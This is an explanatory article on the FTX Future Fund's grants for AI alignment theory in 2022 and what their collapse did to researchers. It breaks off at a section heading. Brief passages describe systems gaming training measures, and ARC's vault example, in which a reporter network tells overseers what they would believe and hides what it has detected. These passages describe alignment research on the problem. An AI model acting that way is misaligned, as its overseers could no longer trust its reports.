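# The FTX Future Fund collapse and the loss of funding for speculative alignment theory

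## What was the FTX Future Fund, and who else paid for alignment research in 2022?

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that made grants and investments between February and November 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came from the founders and executives of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and it stopped operating when FTX went bankrupt. Artificial intelligence was one of its main funding areas, and within a few months it had become a substantial source of money for AI alignment research. This included some mathematical work by people who had no employer or university post and few other places to apply.

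### Alignment theory and why it lives on small grants

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult because a system trained to score well on some measure may raise its score in ways nobody wanted, and a more capable system has more ways to do so. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers change a trained model or its training and measure how its behavior shifts. Alignment theory relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual argument. A theorist might try to define exactly what it would mean for a machine to share a person's goal, then ask under what assumptions a learning procedure would produce such a machine.

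Agent foundations, the most abstract part of alignment theory, is the study of idealised agents and their goals, beliefs and decisions. Textbook models of decision-making usually place the agent outside its world. It receives observations and picks actions, and nothing in the environment can read or alter its reasoning. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about. People can copy or predict it, and it might be able to rewrite its own code. Researchers in agent foundations ask what rational belief and choice mean for an agent in that position, hoping the answers will apply to systems nobody has built yet.

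Newspapers and funders more often use the term "AI safety". Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, wrote in Fortune that researchers usually use it to mean the effort to stop very powerful future AI from destroying humanity, and that they class problems such as racist or sexist software as "AI ethics". Funders' "AI" categories are broader still and include forecasting, policy work, student programs and prizes. The AI totals below therefore include a good deal that is not alignment research, and much more that is not theory.

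Theory of this kind is speculative, meaning its payoff is uncertain, distant and hard for a funder to check along the way. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small donor-supported grantmaker, gave $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to base alignment on a mathematical theory of learning. In the fund's payout report, *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the evaluator Oliver Habryka admitted that he had engaged relatively little with the central agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied instead on positive references and her contributions to other discussions. He guessed that the work would expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to behave, but said he did not much trust his own specific predictions. A funder that insisted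 on understanding the work first would probably have rejected her application.

Such research does not lead to a product, so investors have no reason to pay for it. AI companies employ alignment researchers, but mostly to work on their own models. University departments hire based on publications in established fields, and agent foundations is not one, so there are few academic posts. Feedback is also slow, because a year of good work may produce a definition that turns out to matter five years later, or never.

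Theoretical work is cheap, however, because a theorist needs no computing cluster and the cost is mostly one person's living expenses. Kosoy's grant covered half her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, paid the other half. Even a small fund can afford grants of that size, which allow independent researchers to work without an employer or university post. The arrangement is fragile because these researchers have no institution to support them if the next grant doesn't come.

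### Who ran the Fund, and with whose money

The Fund opened to the public on 28 February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) introduced a team of four: Nick Beckstead (chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had co-founded the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. A fifth member, Avital Balwit, had joined by June.

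Most of the Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, with major contributions from three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. At 20, Bankman-Fried had set out to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could in order to donate it. His fortune was at one point estimated at $22 billion or more (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*), and he had committed to giving all of it away over time. He also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, an AI company. This was a commercial investment, separate from the Fund's grants, but both tied AI research to the same fortune.

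The team planned to distribute at least $100 million in the first year. Newspapers later repeated a larger figure, $1 billion, which was the most the team said it could distribute: "In principle, we'd be able to deploy up to $1B this year." The actual amount would depend on how many good projects the team could find.

In 2022, the Future Fund team most wanted to learn how to give money away at scale. They described their main goal as running bold, decisive tests of funding models, and they were especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Alignment theory is poorly suited to that kind of growth, because a mathematician working on theory cannot spend $50 million. It suited the funding experiments better, since these relied on outsiders to find people and ideas the team had not heard of.

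### Three routes to a grant

The Fund's favourite experiment was regranting. It gave outside people, called regrantors, budgets for recommending grants, which were called regrants. When announcing the program, the FTX Future Fund (2022) explained that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, but people scattered through a field may. The program began with about 20 regrantors, whose budgets would typically start at $250,000. By April it had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly toward the lower end. At least 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a streamlined form. The Fund set aside more than $100 million for a trial of about six months, to run until the end of September.

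A regrant went through the following steps:

1. The regrantor found a person or project, often through their own network, and settled the details with them.
2. The regrantor sent the Fund a recommendation, to be charged against their budget.
3. Staff screened it, chiefly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the surrounding community. They left most of the judgement of quality to the regrantor.
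4. The Fund usually approved within 72 hours and arranged payment.

Regrantors earned a fee that depended on the volume and quality of their grants, including whether the Fund later supported the projects they had started. The Fund was less willing to approve regrants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because it wanted to fund new things. It did not publish the regrantors' names.

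The Fund's speed could affect a recipient's choice of career. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity full time. The Fund approved it within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's offer. By comparison, Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF's median response time was 29 days.

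By mid-June more than half the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. Staff estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. On that estimate, roughly $6 million of the $31 million committed by then depended on the regrantors' judgement alone.

The open call was more conventional. Anyone could apply between 28 February and 21 March, and the Fund received more than 1,700 applications. Initial reviewers scored them out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the Fund supported 18% of those, or about 60 of the 69 applications it funded. Most applicants heard back within roughly two weeks, but about 12% of cases took longer. Staff picked out one award, to a Cornell mathematician for alignment theory, as a notable find, but they were generally disappointed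 with the call. It had taken about twice the time they hoped, and most of the interesting applications came from people already working in the Fund's areas or already in the effective altruism community. Staff also complained that many proposals were vague, and said they found prototypes and first drafts more interesting than abstract descriptions of future work, which are often all a theorist has at the start of a project.

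Staff also made a few large grants on their own initiative, to projects they already knew and thought were good. These included $15 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a $10 million investment in the vaccine company HelixNano.

### What the Fund had committed by June, and by September

In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million as of mid-June. The breakdown by channel is below. The dollar columns do not add up exactly because the Fund rounded its figures.

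| Channel | All grants and investments | Value | AI grants and investments | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

AI made up 29% of the Fund's grants and 15% of the money. All but one of the 76 AI grants came through regranting or the open call, the two channels the Fund was testing. If Beckstead's team had funded only projects its own staff knew about, it might have made fewer and larger AI grants.

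The mean AI regrant was about $180,000, but one large grant probably raised that average considerably. The largest regrant of all, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of a language model. If the Fund counted Ought under AI, as seems likely, the other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000. More than 20 regrants, worth only $3,000 to $20,000 each, paid university students for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety.

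The whole portfolio was skewed in the same way. The Fund made 119 grants of less than $50,000, which totalled only about $2 million, and 41 grants of $500,000 or more, which totalled $109 million. One cancelled grant to a large organisation could be worth more than all the small personal grants combined, so counting dollars gives a very different picture of who depended on the Fund than counting people does.

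These totals cover committed grants, which the Fund had approved and announced to the recipient but had not necessarily paid. Of the $100 million reserved for regrantors, only $31 million had become grants by mid-June, and no particular researcher could count on the rest. Staff also expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon.

Kahn reported that the Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a brief item on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, attributed more than $160 million to the Fund's staff and a further $50 million or more to regrantors as of the same date. ChainCatcher is the weaker source, but its figure is probably right, because the Fund listed its own grants and its regrants on separate public pages, and a reporter who looked at only the first would have found $160 million.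 If so, total commitments grew by nearly $80 million over the summer. I have seen no September breakdown for AI, so the June figure of $20 million remains the last official one.

The grants the Fund listed were not always paid. It listed a $7.5 million grant to Our World in Data, a research website, but the site's founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that his trustees had turned the offer down after their own checks and that the site never received any money. The Fund's staff never published a final account. They resigned together as FTX was failing, on Thursday 10 November 2022 according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

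### The other funders

Three other grantmakers matter for what came afterwards, and they differed greatly in size and in whom they would pay.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that it recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, but these covered causes ranging from malaria to farm animal welfare, and its available assets lost almost half their value that year. Its AI grants tended to be large. In November 2022, it gave $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for general support. In April, it had put $14,459,002 into alignment projects working with deep learning systems, the kind behind present-day AI. The April funding equaled more than 70% of the Future Fund's AI total in June, and its terms favored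 work on trained models over pure theory. Open Philanthropy also ran open calls for individuals and small projects, so independent researchers could still seek funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a process for advising donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune with Skype. It distributed $8.063 million in the first half of 2022 and $10 million in the second (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). The money went mostly to organisations, not all of them concerned with AI. The largest grants in the two rounds were $1,274,000 to Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022), and $2,179,000 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that worked partly on theory.

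SFF's selection method suited speculative work better than a committee vote would have. Each of five or six advisers specified how valuable each additional dollar given to an applicant would be, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each adviser. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), this method generally favors projects that excite at least one adviser, not necessarily all of them. A project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs received $170,000 this way. But SFF ran only two rounds a year, and individuals usually needed a charity to receive the money on their behalf.

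The LTFF was the closest substitute for a regrantor. It is part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds, and Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, now lists it as the Transformative AI Fund. The fund specialized in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022.

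The Future Fund's 60 AI regrants, made in under four months, totaled about $11 million, nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out across all its causes in sixteen months. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so the LTFF was only partly a separate source of money.

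## Which alignment theory had FTX money behind it?

Two grants on the Future Fund's public list, totaling $1.7 million, were clearly for alignment theory. The larger went to a group at Cornell University under the mathematician Lionel Levine, and the smaller funded a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy. The FTX Foundation also gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in a grant that is not on the list. The Fund also supported other projects that were, or may have been, partly theoretical, and many small regrants that it never described publicly.

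### Sorting the public list

In late July 2022 the list had 112 entries, each with a recipient, an amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. Thirty-three were for AI safety in a broad sense, and the table below groups them by the purpose the Fund stated.

A grant counts as theory if it was for mathematical or conceptual work on making AI systems pursue intended goals. It counts as experimental if its description mentions trained models, algorithms to build and test, computing power or a machine-learning competition. Field-building means training, recruitment, introductory material and writing for the public. Forecasting and policy have their own row because they deal with when advanced AI might arrive and how to govern it, rather than how to align it. A grant is doubtful if it mixes theory with something else, or if its description is too short to classify it.

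| Type | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clear theory | 2 | $1.70M |
| Experimental | 12 | $7.86M |
| Field-building | 6 | $1.09M |
| Forecasting and policy | 3 | $0.56M |
| Doubtful | 10 | $1.53M |
| All AI safety grants on the list | 33 | $12.74M |

Some of these placements are arguable. The Fund gave $272,000 to Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a conceptual project classed here as forecasting because it dealt with how likely various disasters are. Daniel Brown at the University of Utah received $280,000 for research on checking whether a system's values match a person's. That problem has a mathematical side, but Brown also planned user studies and experiments, so the grant is classed as experimental.

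The table omits two larger grants. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for work on skilled immigration and AI policy, and immigration was probably the main focus. Lightcone Infrastructure received $2 million, partly to run LessWrong, the web forum where much agent foundations work first appears. But Lightcone also ran conferences and an office, and counting its whole grant as theory because of LessWrong would more than double the theory total.

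### Levine's group at Cornell

The Cornell grant was worth $1.5 million, or 88% of the money on the list that clearly went to theory. Kosoy's two funders were together paying her about $100,000 a year. At that rate, $1.5 million would cover fifteen years of one person's work, less whatever the university took for overheads. The grant was also unusual because very few people in alignment theory had a permanent post in a mathematics department with doctoral students, as Levine already did. His earlier research was in probability and combinatorics.

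The Fund described the project in one sentence, stating that Levine, his students and his collaborators would "work on alignment theory research at the Cornell math department". It named no particular problem. Levine's later publications are therefore the best guide to the kind of work the money might have funded, though he may have proposed something else in 2022.

One of them is about beliefs that contradict each other. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, asked how to measure the size of a contradiction and how to repair it. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for tomorrow:

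- rain: 50%
- warm and rainy: 30%
- cold and rainy: 40%

If every rainy day is either warm or cold, the last two probabilities should add up to the first. They add up to 70%, so no probability distribution fits all three numbers, and the beliefs are incoherent.

Hess and Levine measure the incoherence as the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest coherent set. In symbols, if q is the list of stated probabilities and p is any coherent list, the incoherence is the smallest possible value of

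L(p, q) = ℓ(p₁, q₁) + ℓ(p₂, q₂) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ),

where ℓ is some measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With the squared difference as ℓ, the nearest coherent forecast to the one above is 56.7% for rain, 23.3% for warm and rainy, and 33.3% for cold and rainy. Each number has moved by 6.7 percentage points, and the incoherence is 3 × 0.067², or about 0.013.

Hess and Levine build on an earlier theorem by Predd and colleagues about forecasting contests that reward honest probabilities. If the measure of distance matches the contest's scoring rule, the repaired forecast scores better than the original incoherent one whatever the weather. In the example, the usual squared-error penalty is 0.013 lower for the repaired forecast whether the day is warm and rainy, cold and rainy, or dry.

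This matters for alignment because language models sometimes output statements that conflict with information in their own internal states, for example when the prompt contains falsehoods. An existing method trains a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's internal activity and returns a probability that a given claim is true. The training data doesn't label claims as true or false. Training only pushes the probe to give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to one, and to avoid probabilities near one half. Hess and Levine proposed extending this to many probes, many rephrasings of a claim and many logically related claims, using their measure of incoherence as the quantity to minimise. They suggest that if the probes can reach a low value, it makes sense to speak of the model as having beliefs about those claims. Otherwise, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes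 have missed them.

Levine's interests had broadened by then. In a Cambridge talk, *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) asked what mathematicians could contribute to the field and illustrated the strengths and weaknesses of language models with a problem from his own specialty, a model of wandering particles called Activated Random Walk. His group might well have mixed theorems with tests of real models, so the label "clear theory" depends on the Fund's wording in 2022. The Cornell work continued after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* describes a grant of $342,645 for Levine's alignment research, less than a quarter of the Future Fund's figure.

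### A mathematician for the learning-theoretic agenda

The second clear case was a regrant of $200,000 to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and advocacy organisation, to pay a mathematician to work with Kosoy on her learning-theoretic agenda for between one and a half and three years. Kosoy's own income did not depend on it. As Bergal and colleagues describe, the Long-Term Future Fund had already made her a similar grant in late 2020, before the two-year award it shared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The FTX money would have added a second person for about the same total as Kosoy's two-year stipend, a large addition to an agenda that hardly anyone else could explain.

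The agenda starts from a standard idea in the mathematics of learning. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it actually collects and the reward it would have collected had it known from the beginning how its environment works. Take a machine with two levers, one of which pays out a coin 60% of the time and the other 40%. The agent does not know which is which. Over 10,000 pulls:

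- An agent that already knew the better lever would expect 6,000 coins.
- An agent that pulls at random expects 5,000 coins, so its regret is 1,000.
- An agent that tries each lever 100 times and then sticks with the one that paid more has a regret of under 30. It loses about 20 coins during the trial period, and a few more on average because it occasionally settles on the wrong lever.

A regret bound is a theorem that limits this loss for every environment in some stated class. A typical bound has the form

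regret after T rounds ≤ C × √T,

where C is a constant. The average loss per round is then at most C/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The agent learns, in other words, and the theorem covers environments that nobody has tried it in.

That last property makes regret bounds attractive for alignment. If a system had to learn a person's goals instead of a lever's payout rate, a suitable bound would guarantee that it ends up serving those goals nearly as well as if it had understood them all along. Testing cannot guarantee this for situations outside the tests.

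But the usual proofs rely on assumptions that fail for a powerful AI system, such as the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. The agent above learned by pulling both levers a hundred times. If one lever blows up the building, any strategy that relies on the agent's own trials is useless, because the agent has to choose a lever before it has any evidence. Kosoy has studied agents that can hand a decision over to a human adviser who knows which actions to avoid. A bound is possible again for these agents.

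The other assumption is that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of ways the world might be, gives each a probability and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. Its predictions usually become good if the true description is on the list, but they may never improve if it isn't. For example, a learner might consider only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time, and give them equal probability. If it then sees a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, it will never learn the pattern, however many flips it sees. After every even number of flips, the evidence cancels out and the two coins are equally probable again. After every odd number, the learner leans slightly towards heads, just before tails comes up.

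A richer list of hypotheses would fix this example but not the general problem. The world an AI system has to model contains the system's own hardware, other computers at least as large, and people who may react to what it does. The list would include the truth only if the system could hold an exact model of all of this, including itself, and the system is too small to do that.

Kosoy and a collaborator developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A hypothesis in their theory can be incomplete. It might state that every second flip is tails and leave the other flips entirely open, so that it corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions and not just one. The agent then picks the course of action with the best guaranteed result:

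choose the policy that maximises the minimum of expected reward over all distributions in the set.

A partial description can be true even when the agent is far too small to hold a full one, so an agent that works with partial descriptions has some chance of satisfying the conditions of a theorem. The drawback is that the agent is cautious, because it plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows. The research programme aimed to rebuild learning theory using partial descriptions, prove regret bounds for it, and then extend it to agents that learn what a user wants. That is many steps of hard mathematics away from any working system, and a mathematician who joined for two years would have been trying to complete one or two of them.

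### ARC and the diamond in the vault

ARC worked on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem closer to present-day machine learning, though its work was mostly theoretical. A trained system may contain information about the world that its human overseers lack, and ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report that information honestly.

ARC's standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system operates the doors, locks and robot arms, and the owners watch through a camera. They train a large neural network, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, then search for actions whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. One such sequence lets in a thief, who takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the predicted video still shows the diamond. To predict that video correctly, though, the network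 has probably had to represent the theft and the photograph somewhere in its internal activity, and the owners want to extract that information.

So they train a second network, the reporter, to look at the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" For training they use cases in which they are sure of the answer. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would pass this training:

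- The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location, and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and answers with that.

The human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers on every case the owners have labelled correctly. Their answers differ only when the camera has misled people, as with the photograph, and by then it is too late. More training data of the same kind doesn't help. Cases that fooled the owners make things worse, because the wrong labels reward the human simulator and penalise the direct translator.

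ARC treated this as a game between two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world where the method still produces the human simulator. For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters, hoping that imitating a person is more complicated than reading off a fact. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. The builder then has to repair the proposal or start again. ARC was looking for a method that would work in every plausible case a breaker could describe. The work counts as theory, even though its subject is neural networks, because a breaker can refute a proposal with a plausible case and doesn't need to train a model.

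Levine's later work on coherence addresses a related problem, and the vault example shows a limit of that work. A probe whose outputs obey the laws of probability could equally have found what the network represents as true or what a sensible person would believe, since a sensible person's beliefs are coherent too.

ARC's problem had more support than most alignment theory. In early 2022 ARC ran a public contest for solutions, and Bergal and colleagues report a Long-Term Future Fund grant for a retreat where the winners could meet professional researchers. (They give the amount as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another.) ARC reported in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its FTX grant was $1.25 million and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It later returned the money. ARC did not tie the grant to a particular project, and in 2022 it was also starting to test language models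 for dangerous abilities, so counting the full $1.25 million as theory funding probably overstates the amount.

### Grants that were partly theory

The ten doubtful grants are listed here with the reason for the doubt.

| Recipient | Amount | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Statistical arguments about existential risk, plus AI risk research, outreach and policy |
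| ALTER, general grant | $320,000 | Conferences and grants to draw academics into AI safety, plus policy on biological risks |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries and the costs of a physical camp |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Coaching, events and training for alignment researchers |
| Prometheus Science Bowl | $100,000 | Student contest on eliciting latent knowledge |
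| Claudia Shi, Columbia University | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student in AI safety |
| David Xu | $50,000 | Six months of AI safety research, topic not given |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Three months of AI safety research, topic not given |
| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | A summer of alignment research, topic not given |
| Kris Shrishak | $28,000 | How cryptography might apply to AI safety |

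Of these grants, Häggström's has the strongest case for being counted as alignment theory. He is a mathematical statistician, and the work he proposed was plainly theoretical, but only part of it concerned alignment. The student contest was about a theoretical problem, but its purpose was to interest high school and college students in the field, and they were unlikely to solve it. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams for research projects, some of them conceptual. A theorist might have done a first project there, but most of the money was for running the camp.

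It is unclear whether the personal grants funded theory, because the Fund described them only briefly. Xu, Kwa and Scher received $116,000 between them, less than 1% of the listed AI money. If all three were doing theory, the dollar total would barely change, but the number of clear theory grants on the list would rise from two to five.

### How much of the AI money was theory

The Fund's last official figure for AI, from mid-June 2022, was $20 million. The grants on the list that were clearly for theory total $1.7 million ($1.5 million plus $0.2 million), and ARC's $1.25 million raises that to $2.95 million. The ten doubtful grants would add another $1.53 million if all of that money had gone to theory.

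| What counts as theory | Amount | As a share of $20M |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and the ALTER mathematician | $1.70M | 8.5% |
| The same, plus ARC | $2.95M | 15% |
| Levine, the ALTER mathematician and all ten doubtful grants | $3.23M | 16% |
| All of these, plus ARC | $4.48M | 22% |

The percentages are rough because the list is about six weeks newer than the $20 million total, which may not include a few of its entries. It is also unclear whether ARC's grant came from the Future Fund. ARC named the FTX Foundation as the donor, while *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 news item that draws on New York Times reporting, attributes the grant to the Future Fund itself. If the grant came from outside the Fund, the second row should be $2.95 million out of $21.25 million, or 14%, which makes little difference.

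The bottom row is an upper bound for the grants named so far, because it counts a camp's logistics and a biosecurity policy programme as alignment theory. A share of 9% to 15% is more believable. That range depends heavily on the Cornell grant to one professor. Without it, the grants on the list that were clearly for theory would have totalled $200,000, or 1% of the AI total.

The $5 million regrant to Ought was bigger than everything in the bottom row put together. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, was connected to alignment through the idea of supervising an AI system's process, in which people check the individual steps of its reasoning instead of rewarding it only for final results. There is a conceptual argument behind that idea, but Ought pursued it by building software, which needs engineers and computing power. Ought could use $5 million for this, far more than a mathematician with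 one collaborator could use, so theory would have received a small share of the dollars even if the Fund had liked it as much as anything else.

The share is smaller still when compared with wider measures of FTX's spending on AI. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that FTX gave or promised $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations, including $500 million invested in Anthropic and $30 million from the Future Fund for AI safety. Levine, the ALTER mathematician and ARC together account for about a tenth of the $30 million and about half a percent of the $530 million.

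### What the list leaves out

The public list of regrants is far from complete. It shows 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million, but the FTX Future Fund had counted 168 worth $31 million by mid-June. Small regrants are missing most often. The Fund had made 110 regrants of less than $50,000, but the list includes only 13 of that size, none below $25,000, and omits all the summer grants for students. Independent theorists, who had the fewest funding alternatives, would mostly have received small grants, so the list covers them least well.

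The list includes about 20 of the 60 AI regrants, worth $7.5 million of the $11 million total. The missing 40 or so were worth roughly $3.5 million. The student grants, more than 20 of them at no more than $20,000 each, can hardly have totaled more than half a million dollars. That leaves around $3 million for perhaps 20 other AI regrants, averaging about $150,000 each, enough to fund a researcher for a year or more. The Fund's staff also made one AI grant of about $5 million that has no match on the list. A theory project of that size would have been extraordinary in 2022, so this grant was probably for something else.

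At least one of the missing regrants went to a theorist. Ben Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois who works on decision theory and increasingly on alignment. The university's *Ben Levinstein* profile lists FTX's regranting program among his funders, alongside the Mellon Foundation and Open Philanthropy, but gives no amount. Levinstein has sometimes defended functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. This approach matters if others can copy or predict the agent, and it makes his work a close fit for agent foundations. The $1.7 million figure is therefore too low by at least the size of his regrant.

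The July list is missing experimental researchers too. One is Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy later made a $350,000 grant for his research on how neural networks generalise, under a call for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. The gaps in the list therefore don't show that theory's share was higher than the table suggests, since the missing money may have gone as heavily to experimental work as the rest did.

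The list also doesn't cover anything the Fund approved between late July and November. If the $30 million figure for AI safety is right, the Fund committed about $10 million to the field after its June update, on top of about $20 million before it. The Fund may have first promised money to some theorists in the last weeks before the collapse, when it had little time left to pay them.

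## What happened to grants that had been promised or already paid?

How badly the collapse hurt researchers depended on whether their grants had been paid. Those still waiting for a Future Fund payment when FTX failed had no realistic chance of receiving it, and many who had already been paid were later asked to return the money.

- If the Fund had promised a grant but not paid it, the researcher had often made plans around the money, and perhaps turned down other offers.
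- If the Fund had paid and the money was still in the bank, the researcher could not safely spend it.
- If the researcher had already spent the money, they could still owe it.
- If the researcher had only hoped for a grant, they lost a likely source of support but had nothing to show for it.

A long project could be in several of these positions at once. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried family foundation separate from the Fund. It received the first part in February 2022, but Kahn reported that the foundation had put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the Future Fund, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $160 million or more it had awarded by September reached its recipients.

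### The week FTX failed

FTX had secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also controlled, use FTX customers' deposits. Some of that money went into investments, property and donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their funds in early November 2022, the exchange could not pay them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Howcroft's (2023) Reuters report from London, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, dates both events to the 11th, probably because Thursday evening in the United States is already Friday in Britain.

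In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the Fund. They said the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, and apologised. They offered to answer grantees' questions by email as best they could, but only as private individuals. Their resignations left grantees with nobody to contact who could release a payment.

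### Grants that never arrived

Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. The Future Fund had approved a $158,000 grant towards his tuition of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. He told Howcroft that when he saw the news about FTX, he did not at first realise that it affected him.

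His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February, less than three months after the bankruptcy. Many grantmakers take longer than that to decide on an application. PhD funding also usually follows an annual cycle, and a student who loses a grant in November has already missed most of it.

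Kettnaker's is the best-documented case of a researcher who had to stop because an FTX grant fell through, but it is only one case, and his subject was close to alignment theory without clearly belonging to it. Howcroft found that many other academics had relied on the Fund. It had announced grants of more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at leading universities, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects. Howcroft did not establish how many of these grants remained unpaid.

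An unpaid grantee had little chance of collecting the money in court. Under US law, a promise to make a gift is generally not binding, though a court may enforce one if the recipient reasonably relied on it. Even then, the grantee would have been suing a foundation that had stopped operating and whose money had come from the bankrupt companies.

People whom FTX owed for work were in a stronger position. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, wanted to direct $650,000 of his bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), he won in bankruptcy court in January 2026, and the trust recovering money for FTX's creditors filed an appeal. The nonprofit may receive the money because Rheingans-Yoo had a claim to it as pay, whereas Kettnaker had only a promise. Kettnaker's best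 hope was another funder, and Open Philanthropy soon invited affected grantees to apply.

### Money that nobody had promised yet

If ChainCatcher's figures are right, regrantors had committed a little over $50 million of their $100 million reserve by 1 September 2022, so up to about half was still unspent a month before the regranting trial was due to end.

AI projects received about 35% of the regranting money committed by mid-June. If regrantors had spent the rest of their budgets in the same proportion, AI projects would have received about $17 million more. That is a generous guess, because many regrantors had been slow to start and they were not required to make any grants. The Fund might also have renewed the program with more money, or ended it.

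Researchers without a written offer could also lose a good deal when this money disappeared. Those still in talks with a regrantor had to start again with a funder who might never have heard of them. They appear on no list of grantees and had no written offer to show Open Philanthropy when it offered to help.

Organisations had also planned around FTX's future giving. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, completed its $16.5 million purchase of a hotel property in Berkeley on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. It spent about $6 million turning the property into a conference and research campus called Lighthaven. According to Lightcone's November 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but encouraged the organisation to expand aggressively. Lightcone had therefore not planned for the campus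 to break even, and expected to need about $1 million a year in donations to run it. FTX's collapse then removed the field's largest new donor. Fortunately for Lightcone, demand for the venue turned out much higher than it had projected.

### Why a bankrupt company can ask for a gift back

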